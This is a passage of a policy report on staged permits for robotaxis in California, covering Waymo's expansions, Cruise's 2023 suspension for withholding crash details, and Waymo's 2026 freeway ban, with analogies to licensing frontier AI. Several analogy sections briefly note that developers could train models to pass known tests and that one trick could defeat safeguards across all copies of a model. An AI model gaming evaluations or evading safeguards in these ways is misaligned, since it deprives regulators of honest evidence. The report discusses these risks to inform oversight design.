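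Companies can also game frequent measures. If a permit depends on disengagements, a company has a reason to tell its test drivers to wait longer before taking the wheel, which is the opposite of what a regulator wants. A company could also clear a stalled car just before the 15-minute mark, or add easy miles on quiet streets to lower every rate. SFCTA would address the last problem by requiring companies to report mileage by area, road type and time of day, so that officials can compare driving under similar conditions.

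Tying permits to performance also requires someone to collect the data and let others check it. Federal records show 681 reported collisions involving autonomous vehicles in San Francisco between July 2021 and May 2025, but SFCTA could not calculate each company's collision rate because total mileage was not public. Companies had heavily redacted their reports to the CPUC, and some of their confidentiality claims had been awaiting a decision for more than three years.

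Even a clear numerical standard has little effect if no one measures compliance. SFMTA objected that the draft rules required no data on how often companies met the 30-second limit for answering emergency officials. In December 2025, after the DMV revised the draft, SFMTA again asked for this data, in the form of monthly counts of calls connected within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes.

### The dispute over numbers

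The California DMV is reluctant to prescribe a single safety standard, and it gives other reasons for its approach that are relevant to numerical thresholds. The industry collectively opposed more reporting of disengagements, arguing that other measures were more directly connected to safety, and the department agreed. The DMV also narrowed its definition of hard braking, because sudden braking can be the right response to a hazard and a broad count could mislead the public about safety.

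These are good objections to particular measures, including SFCTA's disengagement threshold, but they are weaker against injury rates. Companies that use different engineering methods can still report injuries per mile, and SFCTA pointed out that NHTSA and Waymo already use crash rates to assess safety.

The word "unreasonable" appears throughout the DMV's rules. The DMV explained in one provision that the word brought the text closer to NHTSA's standard for investigating defects. That ties the state's language to an established federal test, but it does not give Alder a numerical target.

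The DMV moved closer to SFCTA's position on data by requiring mileage reports from deployed fleets in its final rules, which SFCTA had found missing from the first draft. But it moved further from SFCTA's position on safety cases. The draft would have required companies to submit an updated safety case within ten business days of a material change, and SFCTA wanted the DMV to decide which changes were material. The DMV dropped the requirement after commenters called it burdensome and the term "material change" unclear. It now receives a new description of the safety case only with an application or when it asks for one.

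SFCTA concedes that serious events become frequent enough to assess only after deployment, so injury thresholds are better suited to controlling growth than to deciding whether to permit the first driverless car. A regulator could approve a small fleet based on a safety case and its own judgment, then require the measured injury rate to meet a threshold before the fleet grows from 340 cars to 1,700. California has no such requirement for increasing fleet size.

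### Gates for AI models

A regulator of frontier AI could copy the mileage minimum fairly easily by requiring a developer to run a list of tests, describe its safety case and spend eight weeks with selected partners before a public release. Developers would know what to do, and officials could check that they had done it. But a dangerous model could pass all of these steps, just as a dangerous car can complete 50,000 miles. The regulator would also need a power like the DMV's to refuse a release on its own judgment, and staff able to judge the evidence.

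To tie each stage of a model's release to measured performance, a regulator would have to choose a harm to count, a unit of use to divide it by, and an acceptable rate. For cars, regulators can already count injuries per mile and compare the rate with that of human drivers. A model's harms might be counted per conversation or completed task, but there is no obvious human rate to compare the result with. Many harms would also go uncounted, because a developer may never learn that someone used its model to write a fraudulent email, whereas a crash usually leaves damage and witnesses.

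Rare, severe harms would be even harder to measure than traffic deaths. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one conversation in a billion led to such a harm, partners would have to complete 3 billion conversations without a case. Even that result would apply only to people who used the model as the partners had.

The regulator would probably have to measure something that happens more often, as SFCTA does with stopped cars. It could count how often expert testers get past a model's safeguards, or test whether the model can complete a dangerous task. The second measure is closer to the capability thresholds AI developers set for themselves. Such tests can produce results before release, but the regulator would need access to the model to verify the results and some evidence that they predict real harm. It would also have to keep part of the test secret, because a developer that knew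 the questions could train its model to pass.

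## Waymo's expansion by area, road type and number of trips

Waymo runs the only large commercial robotaxi service in California, and most of its growth came under the DMV's 2018 rules, before the state set minimum test miles. The state had to approve each new area, but Waymo decided how many cars to run there and how many rides to sell.

### Approvals from 2018 to 2025

California's rules for driverless cars took effect on April 2, 2018. That October, the DMV gave Waymo a driverless testing permit for a few towns in Silicon Valley. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), the company received its DMV deployment permit on September 30, 2021, and entered the CPUC's four passenger programs between July 2019 and August 2023. In the last step, on August 10, 2023, the CPUC's commissioners approved paid driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County, eight months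 after Waymo applied.

Waymo has since expanded its paid driverless service three times. Each time, the DMV approved the new area before staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved paid rides there. The dates come from the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

| DMV approval | Filing with the CPUC | CPUC staff approval | What the expansion added |
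|---|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula |
| March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | More of the Peninsula, and San José |
| November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | More of Northern and Southern California, including Sacramento and San Diego, and a new vehicle |

The third expansion was by far the largest. Before it, Waymo's permit covered the Peninsula, San José and an area mainly within the Los Angeles city limits. Afterwards it covered the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Such a change now requires 25,000 test miles, which the 2018 rules did not require.

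On November 12, 2025, Waymo also began offering freeway rides to selected public riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix when a freeway was "meaningfully faster," according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US* (2025). In California, this did not require a new DMV approval because freeways had been part of Waymo's approved operational design domain since March 2025 at the latest, but the company tested freeway rides with employees and guests before offering them to the public.

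By the end of November 2025, the DMV allowed Waymo to operate on every type of road a taxi might use, at all speed limits and hours, and in all weather except widespread snow or ice. The DMV otherwise limited only which vehicles Waymo could use and where it could operate, and the approved area now included most of the state's large cities.

Within that domain, Waymo sets its own stages. It told the CPUC that it may change the operating limits of some or all of its cars at any time, and that it completes a validation process before it removes the driver in a new area. This may be a careful way to expand, but no regulator has to approve each step.

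### The CPUC's approval of August 2026

An advice letter asks the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to approve something under rules it has already made. A company's first application to sell driverless rides is a Tier 3 letter, which goes to the commissioners. If the company later wants to make changes that would "materially affect the approaches" in its passenger safety plan, it files a Tier 2 letter, which staff can approve. The CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* explains that opponents can ask the commissioners to review the staff's decision, but the approval stays in effect in the meantime. Opponents of the 2024 expansion asked for a review, and the commissioners upheld the approval that June.

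Waymo filed its fourth advice letter on January 28, 2026. It attached a map and description of the new domain, the DMV's approval and an updated passenger safety plan. The plan covered the Ojai, an electric vehicle that would join the Jaguars already in service. It also described features that let riders move a pickup point, sound the horn to find their car, or signal from the car's screen that they urgently need help.

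Twenty-nine organizations and individuals wrote in support, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving, groups for blind people and several chambers of commerce. Two San Diego bodies protested. The Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), which runs the city's buses and trolleys, worried that stalled robotaxis would block streets and tracks. It also argued that Waymo would harm the taxi industry, which MTS regulates, and that cities and counties should have a say in whether robotaxis operate there. Its Taxicab Advisory Committee asked the CPUC to reject the letter because robotaxis would put drivers out of work and face less local oversight than taxis.

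CPUC staff ruled that neither protest raised valid grounds. A protest can claim, among other things, that the company failed to give proper notice, that its filing contains material errors, or that the request would break a law or a CPUC order, but it can't object to a policy the CPUC has already adopted. Staff therefore referred the arguments about taxis and local control to a separate rulemaking, and said that the cars' ability to drive safely was a matter for the DMV. Staff had to decide whether the updated plan met the CPUC's requirements, so the supporters' arguments about fewer crashes and better mobility were also out of scope.

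The transit agency's worry about blocked tracks shows the weakness of this division of labor. The agency cited a power failure on December 20, 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped in traffic across San Francisco. The DMV had approved San Diego a month earlier, so it could not have considered the blackout. The CPUC was still reviewing the expansion afterwards, but its staff had no authority to judge how the cars drove. The DMV could still have acted against Waymo's permit, but neither agency had to reconsider the expansion because of the blackout.

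Staff did examine the part of the problem that affected passengers, asking Waymo on May 1 how it protected riders during major disruptions and how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars. Waymo described its incident teams, messages to riders, age checks and method for detecting minors inside a car. Nobody protested the additional material, although the public had only ten days to do so.

On August 14, staff approved the expansion, and Waymo could start selling rides in the new areas the same day. Staff found the safety plan "complete" and the additional answers "responsive." These findings concern whether Waymo supplied the required information, not whether its procedures would work in another blackout. The advice-letter process gives staff little room to go beyond this procedural check.

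### Trips inside the approved area

Robotaxi trips in San Francisco rose from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024, a 112-fold increase, according to SFCTA's count from CPUC data. Commercial trips still had a safety driver in early 2022, so the service also went driverless during this period. Waymo stopped publishing local trip counts in 2025, and later figures cover the whole state.

These monthly totals come from Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles Waymo's CPUC filings. The last column lists the areas where Waymo could charge for driverless rides.

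| Month | Trips in California | Area with CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 72,595 | San Francisco and part of San Mateo County |
| March 2024 | 83,851 | The same, plus parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the Peninsula |
| April 2025 | 776,058 | No change |
| December 2025 | 1,257,187 | The same, plus San José and more of the Peninsula |
| May 2026 | At least 1,454,991 | No change |

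Between March 2024 and April 2025, monthly trips increased more than ninefold without any new approval from the CPUC. Part of the increase came from Waymo opening service in Los Angeles, which the CPUC had already approved, and ending its waitlist in San Francisco. Abdelhalim found in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* that monthly growth reached 50% when Waymo took these two steps in mid-2024. Growth averaged about 15% a month from August 2023 to December 2025, enough to double trips roughly every five months.

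Trip counts also understate how much driving the public is exposed to. In Abdelhalim's data, Waymo's cars had a passenger for about 54% of their miles. They drove the rest while waiting for a request or going to pick someone up, when they could still hit a pedestrian. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* shows that passengers traveled nearly five million miles in September 2025, while the filings show that the cars drove about 6.6 million. A regulator interested in passenger safety might count trips, but total miles better measure the exposure of everyone else on the street.

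Fleet size is harder to establish. Waymo's June 2026 recall covered nearly 3,900 cars, but not all of them were in California. Platform Aeronaut found 87 full vehicle numbers in the filings for the first quarter of 2026 and warns that this is a minimum, because companies can redact them. The best public figure for San Francisco is from Waymo (2026), which told the CPUC that 829 of its cars were in the affected part of the city during the blackout.

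### Why the number of cars matters

Fleet size is not on the list of changes that need approval, and the sections of the California DMV's deployment rules on applications, approval and permit length do not cap it. The notice a company sends each city before deployment must list the roads and hours of operation, but not the number of cars.

The CPUC could treat a much larger fleet as a change that materially affects passenger safety. So far, however, Waymo has updated its plans only when expanding into a new area.

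If the failure rate per trip stays the same, failures grow in proportion to trips. A failure that happens once in a million trips would have occurred about once every 14 months at Waymo's December 2023 volume, and would occur about three times every two months at its May 2026 volume. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* puts Waymo's collision rate in late 2025 at 7.1 per 100,000 trips, without separating scrapes from serious crashes. At that rate, Waymo would have about five collisions a month at December 2023's volume and 89 at December 2025's.

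The total can rise without the streets becoming more dangerous. Waymo claims its cars have 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. If that is right and robotaxi rides replace trips in human-driven cars, growth prevents injuries and a limit on the fleet would delay that benefit. The benefit is smaller if the rides replace bus trips or walking, or if the cars drive many extra miles without passengers. The possible delay is a good argument against a low fixed cap, but not against checking the crash rate before a fleet grows, as SFCTA proposes.

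The San Francisco blackout showed a different reason why fleet size matters. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They then wait for an answer, which usually comes quickly. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at intersections, which added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended service about an hour later.

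Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and some stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic. But according to the California State Assembly, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have vehicles moved and once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

Ten cars with the same software would probably have caused little trouble, because the remote staff could have answered them all. The failure depended on how many cars needed help at once and how many people were available to help. A company can therefore create a new danger by adding cars faster than staff, even if every car drives as well as before. A 50,000-mile test with a small fleet would be unlikely to reveal this danger.

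Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. It told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety issue for the rulemaking to address. It also opposed a required response time for passenger support, partly because staffing and response times may vary as companies expand. A regulator therefore has reason to look at support capacity before a fleet grows, whether or not it sets a fixed response time.

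### What an AI license would have to count

A license for a frontier model would also need to cover what the model may do and how much of it is running. The first includes tool access and autonomy. Tools let a model act on other systems, such as by running code, sending email or making payments. Autonomy can be measured by how long the model works before a person checks the result. A license could list the approved tools and the longest time the model may work unchecked, and require a new application to extend either, much as California does for a new type of road.

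The number of users and the number of running copies both measure volume. A developer can easily report how many users it has, but that figure may count a business with thousands of automated processes the same as one person asking for recipes. The number of copies running at once is closer to fleet size, and it includes internal use, where a developer might run thousands of copies with no outside users. However, some copies do far more work than others, so a regulator might also need to count completed tasks or hours of unsupervised work, as it would count a robotaxi's miles.

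Suppose a model causes serious damage once in every ten million tasks. That would be about once every ten days at a million tasks a day, and ten times a day at 100 million. If the license controlled only tools, autonomy and access tiers, the developer could make that hundredfold increase without asking for permission.

Many failures could also happen at once, as they did in the blackout. Copies of the same model share the same weights, so a trick that defeats one copy's safeguards will probably work on the others. If the developer relies on people to review suspicious activity, more copies can produce more warnings than those people can handle.

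A license could therefore approve a model up to a stated volume of use, perhaps ten times the level at which the developer collected its safety evidence. To exceed that volume, the developer would have to show that the model's failure rate had not risen and that its reviewers could keep up. This would work only while the developer controls the computers running the model or can require its customers to report their use. Once the developer publishes the weights, it cannot count the running copies, so a limit on their number would be unenforceable.

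## The suspension of Cruise's permits in 2023

Until October 2023, Waymo had a large competitor in San Francisco, Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM). Cruise began driverless rides there in 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. On August 10, 2023, the CPUC cleared both companies to expand their paid services. A week later, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck that was responding to an emergency. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

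The DMV needed Cruise's consent because it had no power to order such a cut until 2026. Cruise had good reason to agree, since a refusal might have led to a suspension. By early October, Cruise had arranged to meet the DMV's director on October 3 to discuss expanding its San Francisco fleet. The night before the meeting, one of its cars dragged a woman about 20 feet along 5th Street.

### The crash of October 2

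The most detailed public account comes from two reviews that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. The engineering firm Exponent studied how the car behaved, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel studied what the company told officials.

At about 9:29 p.m., the woman was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one when a Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. The Nissan's driver fled.

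The Cruise car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on with the woman underneath it. It reached 7.7 miles per hour before its monitoring system detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others and stopped it again. It might otherwise have gone further. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues the next day that the cars could drive up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a safe place to pull over.

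Exponent traced the second movement to an error about where the car had hit her. Just before the impact, the car's lidar sensors, which locate objects with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, off to one side. The software therefore recorded a side collision and tried to pull over into the outermost lane, instead of making the emergency stop it would have made after a frontal collision. The car was already in that lane, but it drove on because its map had the lane's edge wrong.

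Exponent found no sign that a hardware failure or software fault contributed. In the terms of California's current safety-case rules, this was mainly a failure in the safety of the intended function, because the design did not handle a person under the car.

Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an alert one would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. The collision is therefore only weak evidence against Cruise's system, but the dragging is strong evidence. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and did not review the company's wider safety practices.

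### What Cruise told officials

Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed any regulator. An engineer described it at 3:45 a.m. on October 3 in an internal channel with 77 members, and more than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where it was discussed. At 6:28 a.m., staff received a 45-second video showing the whole event.

Cruise planned to play this video at the briefings and wait for questions. According to notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting, a senior Cruise lawyer called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly." Nobody from Cruise raised it with NHTSA, the DMV or the CPUC that day.

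| Officials | Briefing on October 3 | What they learned from it | When they had the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video call, 10:30 a.m. | Nothing about the dragging | 1:40 p.m. that day |
| DMV and highway patrol | Meeting, 11:30 a.m. | Nothing about the dragging, by the DMV's account | October 13 |
| CPUC | Phone call, about 12:30 p.m. | Nothing about the dragging | October 19 |
| San Francisco transportation, police and fire officials | Video call, 3:30 p.m. | That the car had moved with the woman under it | Cruise played it during the call |

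During the NHTSA call, the presenter's internet connection kept interrupting the video. Some participants also recalled that he paused it at the impact to take questions and never resumed. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. About an hour later, it filed a mandatory crash report that left out the dragging, although NHTSA had asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" in its instructions. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging had drafted the report. In his 10-day follow-up, he stated that there was nothing to update. Cruise first described the dragging in its 30-day report, on November 3, after GM had pressed for a fuller account.

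Cruise and the DMV disagree about how much footage Cruise showed in their meeting. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) stated that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended recalled showing the full video, though one shared the DMV's recollection, and a check of the presenter's computer did not settle the question. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise probably played the full video, or tried to, but that connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the dragging. The firm considered the dispute irrelevant because Cruise should have told the DMV about the dragging in words and did not.

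The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency. On October 10 it asked Cruise for complete footage from nine cameras. Three days later, Cruise showed officials a longer video from six cameras, without the low front views that captured the impact and dragging most clearly. The officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second version that day.

The Cruise employee who called the CPUC says he offered to show the video and the analyst declined, while the analyst stated in a sworn declaration that the employee made no such offer. Internal messages from before the dispute support the employee's account. Either way, he did not mention the dragging. Cruise's written answers of October 19 came with the full video and disclosed that the car had tried to pull over, but not that it had dragged anyone.

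Cruise's communications staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon of October 3 that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. Senior members of that team had known since the morning that this was false.

### The order of October 24

On October 24, the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, effective immediately. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds. For each permit, one ground concerned road safety and another could apply to what Cruise had told the department.

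| Permit | Ground concerning the driving | Ground concerning disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Section 228.20(b)(6): the vehicles are not safe for the public's operation | Section 228.20(b)(3): the manufacturer misrepresented information about the safety of its technology |
| Driverless testing | Section 227.42(c): a practice requires immediate suspension for the safety of people on the road | Section 227.42(b)(5): an act or omission makes the testing an unreasonable risk to the public |

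The car had been operating under the deployment permit. The California DMV reasoned that Cruise's driverless test cars might react to a pedestrian in the same way, so it suspended the testing permit as well. It also found that Cruise's omission had made it harder for the department to evaluate the cars in time.

The suspension had no end date. To have it lifted, Cruise had to explain the cause of the crash, show that it had tested a fix, and account for its failure to share complete data at the start. It could demand a hearing within 60 days, but the request would not pause the suspension. The DMV left in force Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver, so the company went back to the first stage of California's permit sequence.

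Three days later, Cruise paused its driverless service in every market. In early November it recalled the driving systems of 950 cars and announced new software that would have kept the car still on October 2.

### The question of intent

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. In its January 2024 report, the firm blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. It noted some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV missed the dragging, but gave more weight to Cruise's openness with others. The company had sent NHTSA the full video within hours and played it repeatedly to city officials, who could easily have told the DMV.

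That is a reasonable argument against a coordinated cover-up. However, Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM, and the firm interviewed none of the regulators who had attended the meetings.

Ten months later, Cruise admitted to the crime of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise paid a fine and promised to set up a safety compliance program. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years.

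The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding. The charge concerned a written report, while the law firm based its argument about good faith mainly on the briefings. But the firm had also examined the written report and treated the omission as a failure of legal oversight. A company may admit to an offense to avoid a trial, and prosecutors named no employee in their announcement who chose to leave out the dragging. The evidence supports the conclusion that Cruise filed a false report, but it does not clearly show what the individuals involved intended.

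### Penalties and the end of the robotaxi service

In December 2023, the CPUC ordered Cruise to show why it should not be punished for withholding information and misleading the public. Cruise offered to pay $75,000 in January 2024, and in June the commission approved a settlement with a $112,500 penalty.

*GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* (Chapman, 2024) reported NHTSA's penalty on September 30. NHTSA had found several incomplete crash reports, only two of which concerned the October 2 crash. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, the consent order was dated September 26 and had a two-year term, which NHTSA could extend by a year. Cruise had to submit a plan to improve its reporting and meet with the agency every quarter.

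| Authority | Date | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1,500,000 |
| Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 |

The payments totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company backed by GM. The suspension hurt Cruise far more because it ended the company's driverless service in California. In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise still had not regained its driverless permits by then.

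### Which failure cost Cruise its permits

The DMV cited a safety ground for suspending each permit, so it could have suspended both for the driving alone. But the sequence of events suggests that the department responded more severely because of Cruise's disclosure failure.

The DMV received the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's permits eleven days later. On October 16, officials accused the company of misleading them. That evening, according to a Cruise employee, a DMV official still talked of closing the case before moving on to Cruise's plans for growth. A week later, a consultant told Cruise that the DMV was considering revocation and was angry because it did not believe it had seen the full video. This evidence is secondhand, since the consultant's information came from the governor's office. Other evidence suggests that the driving mattered more. After the suspension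 order, Cruise's chief legal officer described the DMV's main concern as the car's failure to recognize a person underneath it.

In August, the DMV had responded to a crash by negotiating a smaller fleet. If Cruise had described the dragging on October 3, the department might have accepted a similar agreement, perhaps with safety drivers in the cars until the company fixed the software. Such an agreement is much less attractive to a regulator that no longer trusts the company's account. The car's driving gave the DMV enough grounds to suspend Cruise, but the department probably chose suspension over a milder restriction because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging.

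The omission also left a safety decision entirely to Cruise. On October 3, its engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it. The DMV did not know the question had come up, and the cars drove on San Francisco's streets for three more weeks without a fix.

### Was the suspension disproportionate?

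Vogt called the DMV's director on the morning of October 24 and asked whether the department really wanted to suspend a permit over a crash that a human had caused. By Cruise's count, its cars had driven more than five million miles before one injured a pedestrian. Human drivers injure pedestrians every day without anyone taking all similar cars off the road, and Cruise had a software fix within weeks. A suspension, like a cap on fleet size, also delays any safety benefit from replacing human drivers.

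Cruise's record of one pedestrian injury in five million miles is less reassuring than it sounds because it leaves out injuries to passengers and people in other cars. It is also statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in about 200 million miles to one in about 900,000. More importantly, past mileage is weak evidence about a fault that engineers have just found. Cruise's cars shared the same driving software, so a fault that led one car to drag a pedestrian could affect the whole fleet, whereas a human driver's fault would be limited to that driver.

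The DMV also had reason to doubt the record, because Cruise supplied most of it. When NHTSA began investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it listed four incidents. Cruise had reported two, and the other two had appeared only on social media.

An immediate suspension was therefore reasonable while the DMV checked the fix and the company's account. The department had no milder formal order to use, and it let Cruise keep testing with drivers. It is harder to judge whether the suspension needed to last more than a year, because its length also depended on how well Cruise answered the DMV's questions.

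### Candor as a permit condition

A staged permit depends on the company's candor because the company collects most of the evidence. After the crash, Cruise had the camera footage, the sensor data, the remote operators' accounts and more than 100 photographs and videos from the scene, while the DMV had what Cruise chose to show it and what other agencies passed on. If a company leaves out one serious event, the regulator has to wonder what else is missing, and all the company's mileage totals and collision rates become less useful. Performance thresholds like those SFCTA proposed would make the problem worse, because a company could pass by reporting less.

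The disclosure-related grounds for suspending a permit in 2023 did not fit Cruise's conduct well. "Misrepresented" usually means that someone made a false statement, and Cruise could argue that it had said nothing false to the DMV. The ground for suspending testing permits also covered omissions, but only those that made testing an unreasonable risk to the public, so the DMV had to argue that leaving something out of a briefing was itself dangerous.

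Section 228.24 of the 2026 rules is broader, covering "incorrect or misleading information" in any submission to the department. "Incorrect" does not require intent, and "misleading" can cover a true account that leaves out the main fact. The information also need not concern the safety of the technology. On the morning of October 3, a Cruise executive emailed the DMV's director a summary of the crash that left out the dragging. The new wording would probably cover that email, if an email counts as a submission. It is less clear whether it would cover silence during a video call.

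The 2026 rules also close a gap in reporting requirements. In 2023, Cruise concluded that it did not have to file the DMV's narrative collision report because it understood the form to apply only to cars under testing permits. Companies with deployment permits must now file collision reports, so the DMV would have a document to check after a similar collision.

A full duty of candor would go further, requiring a company to disclose information even when no form or official asks for it. A highway patrol official told Cruise on October 16 that it already had such an "affirmative duty." Quinn Emanuel reached much the same view, arguing that regulators need all the material facts about a crash and that a company that plays them a video must still explain those facts.

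The risk is that companies would send regulators everything to protect themselves, or say nothing until their lawyers were certain. Cruise's first press statement also left out the dragging, but the people who wrote it at 12:53 a.m. did not yet know about it. Punishing early mistakes like this would discourage quick reports. A better rule would penalize companies for failing to correct an honest first error promptly, but not for the error itself. By that standard, Cruise's 10-day report is worse than its first report, because the company had had a week to check it against its own video.

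The duty would also have to cover what the company as a whole knows. Otherwise, a company could meet it by assigning the report to someone who had not heard the bad news, as Cruise in effect did with its paralegal. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior engineer or chief safety officer and a regulatory lawyer approve every crash report. A permit could require this and make those people responsible for asking what others in the company have found.

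A license for frontier AI would need a duty of candor even more, because the developer of a hosted model has the usage logs, the test results and the records of which safeguards failed, and a failure inside its systems may leave no witnesses. The DMV found out about the dragging because a crash in downtown San Francisco had brought in several agencies that talked to one another. An AI regulator would need to create comparable sources, for example by taking reports directly from customers, outside security researchers and the developer's employees.

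## The 2026 order barring Waymo from California freeways

The DMV's 2026 rules gave the agency a milder formal order, which it had lacked when dealing with Cruise. About six months after the rules took effect, it used this power to bar Waymo from California freeways when the company's cars kept driving into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo had offered freeway rides to the public for only a year.

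### The construction-zone entries of spring 2026

Waymo cars first entered planned construction zones in Phoenix, where one drove past ramp-closure signs on April 11 and five more did so on April 19, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it tracked and responded to closures.

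On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction zone. The software had either failed to recognize the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. That month, Elliot Slade was riding through a construction zone with police in pursuit. He told CBS News that the car sped up and that he expected to die.

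The committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19. SFist (2026) reported that the pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. On June 8, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo owned them all and updated their software between June 16 and June 29. The new software was supposed to recognize construction zones more reliably, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one.

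Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on June 25, while *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) puts the return in late July. Both dates could be right if Waymo resumed freeway service gradually, with public riders last.

### Eleven more entries

The fix did not last. Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to company recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo said that none caused a collision or injury. On November 6, it had changed its cars' operating limits to reduce their exposure to freeway closures, according to *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (Infobae, 2026), but three cars drove into coned-off roadworks three days later.

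The DMV's public statement described only two incidents from November. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In the other, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were driving slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic, a maneuver called a traffic break. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

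News outlets disagree about the dates of the incidents. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Route 101 entry to November 5 and the Interstate 280 incident to November 6. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* gives the same dates but mentions only one car on November 5. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on Tuesday, November 17, places both incidents in the previous week. Waymo's documents record three entries on November 9, so that is the most likely date for the three cars near Burlingame. November 6 remains the best available date for Interstate 280. If Potter is right about Burlingame, Waymo had two separate three-car entries within five days, which would strengthen the case for an order.

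Most of the eleven incidents became public only through the recall filing. The DMV may also have learned of some of them late, unless Waymo volunteered the information or the department asked for it, because deployed fleets report quarterly and none of these entries required a collision report.

### The order and the recalls

On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. It restricted both the driverless testing permit and the deployment permit, so Waymo could not keep testing empty cars on freeways. The company could still test there with a specialist behind the wheel, and its taxi service continued on surface streets.

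The order became public on November 17. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported that the company had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

The DMV said the November incidents happened despite a "prior restriction" and corrective actions after the May 18 entries. That restriction was probably Waymo's own pause. In June, Waymo said it had "voluntarily restricted freeway operations" and notified state and federal regulators, according to Quartz (2026). The recall report also attributes the May restriction to Waymo's committee and mentions no state order. An unannounced DMV order is less likely but possible, since the department took six days to make its November order public.

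A company that pauses its own service can also decide when to resume it. Waymo judged in June that its fix was good enough, but after November 11 it also needed the DMV's agreement.

Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. One concerned closed freeway lanes and covered 4,488 cars, apparently the whole national fleet. Waymo had no final remedy yet, so it kept the cars off freeways. The other recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a crash on May 8, when a robotaxi stopped for an officer's signal, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, then drove forward and hit another vehicle, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

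The freeway order still appeared to be in force on November 30, when Rivers reported that Waymo was working on a fix. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

### How an immediate restriction works

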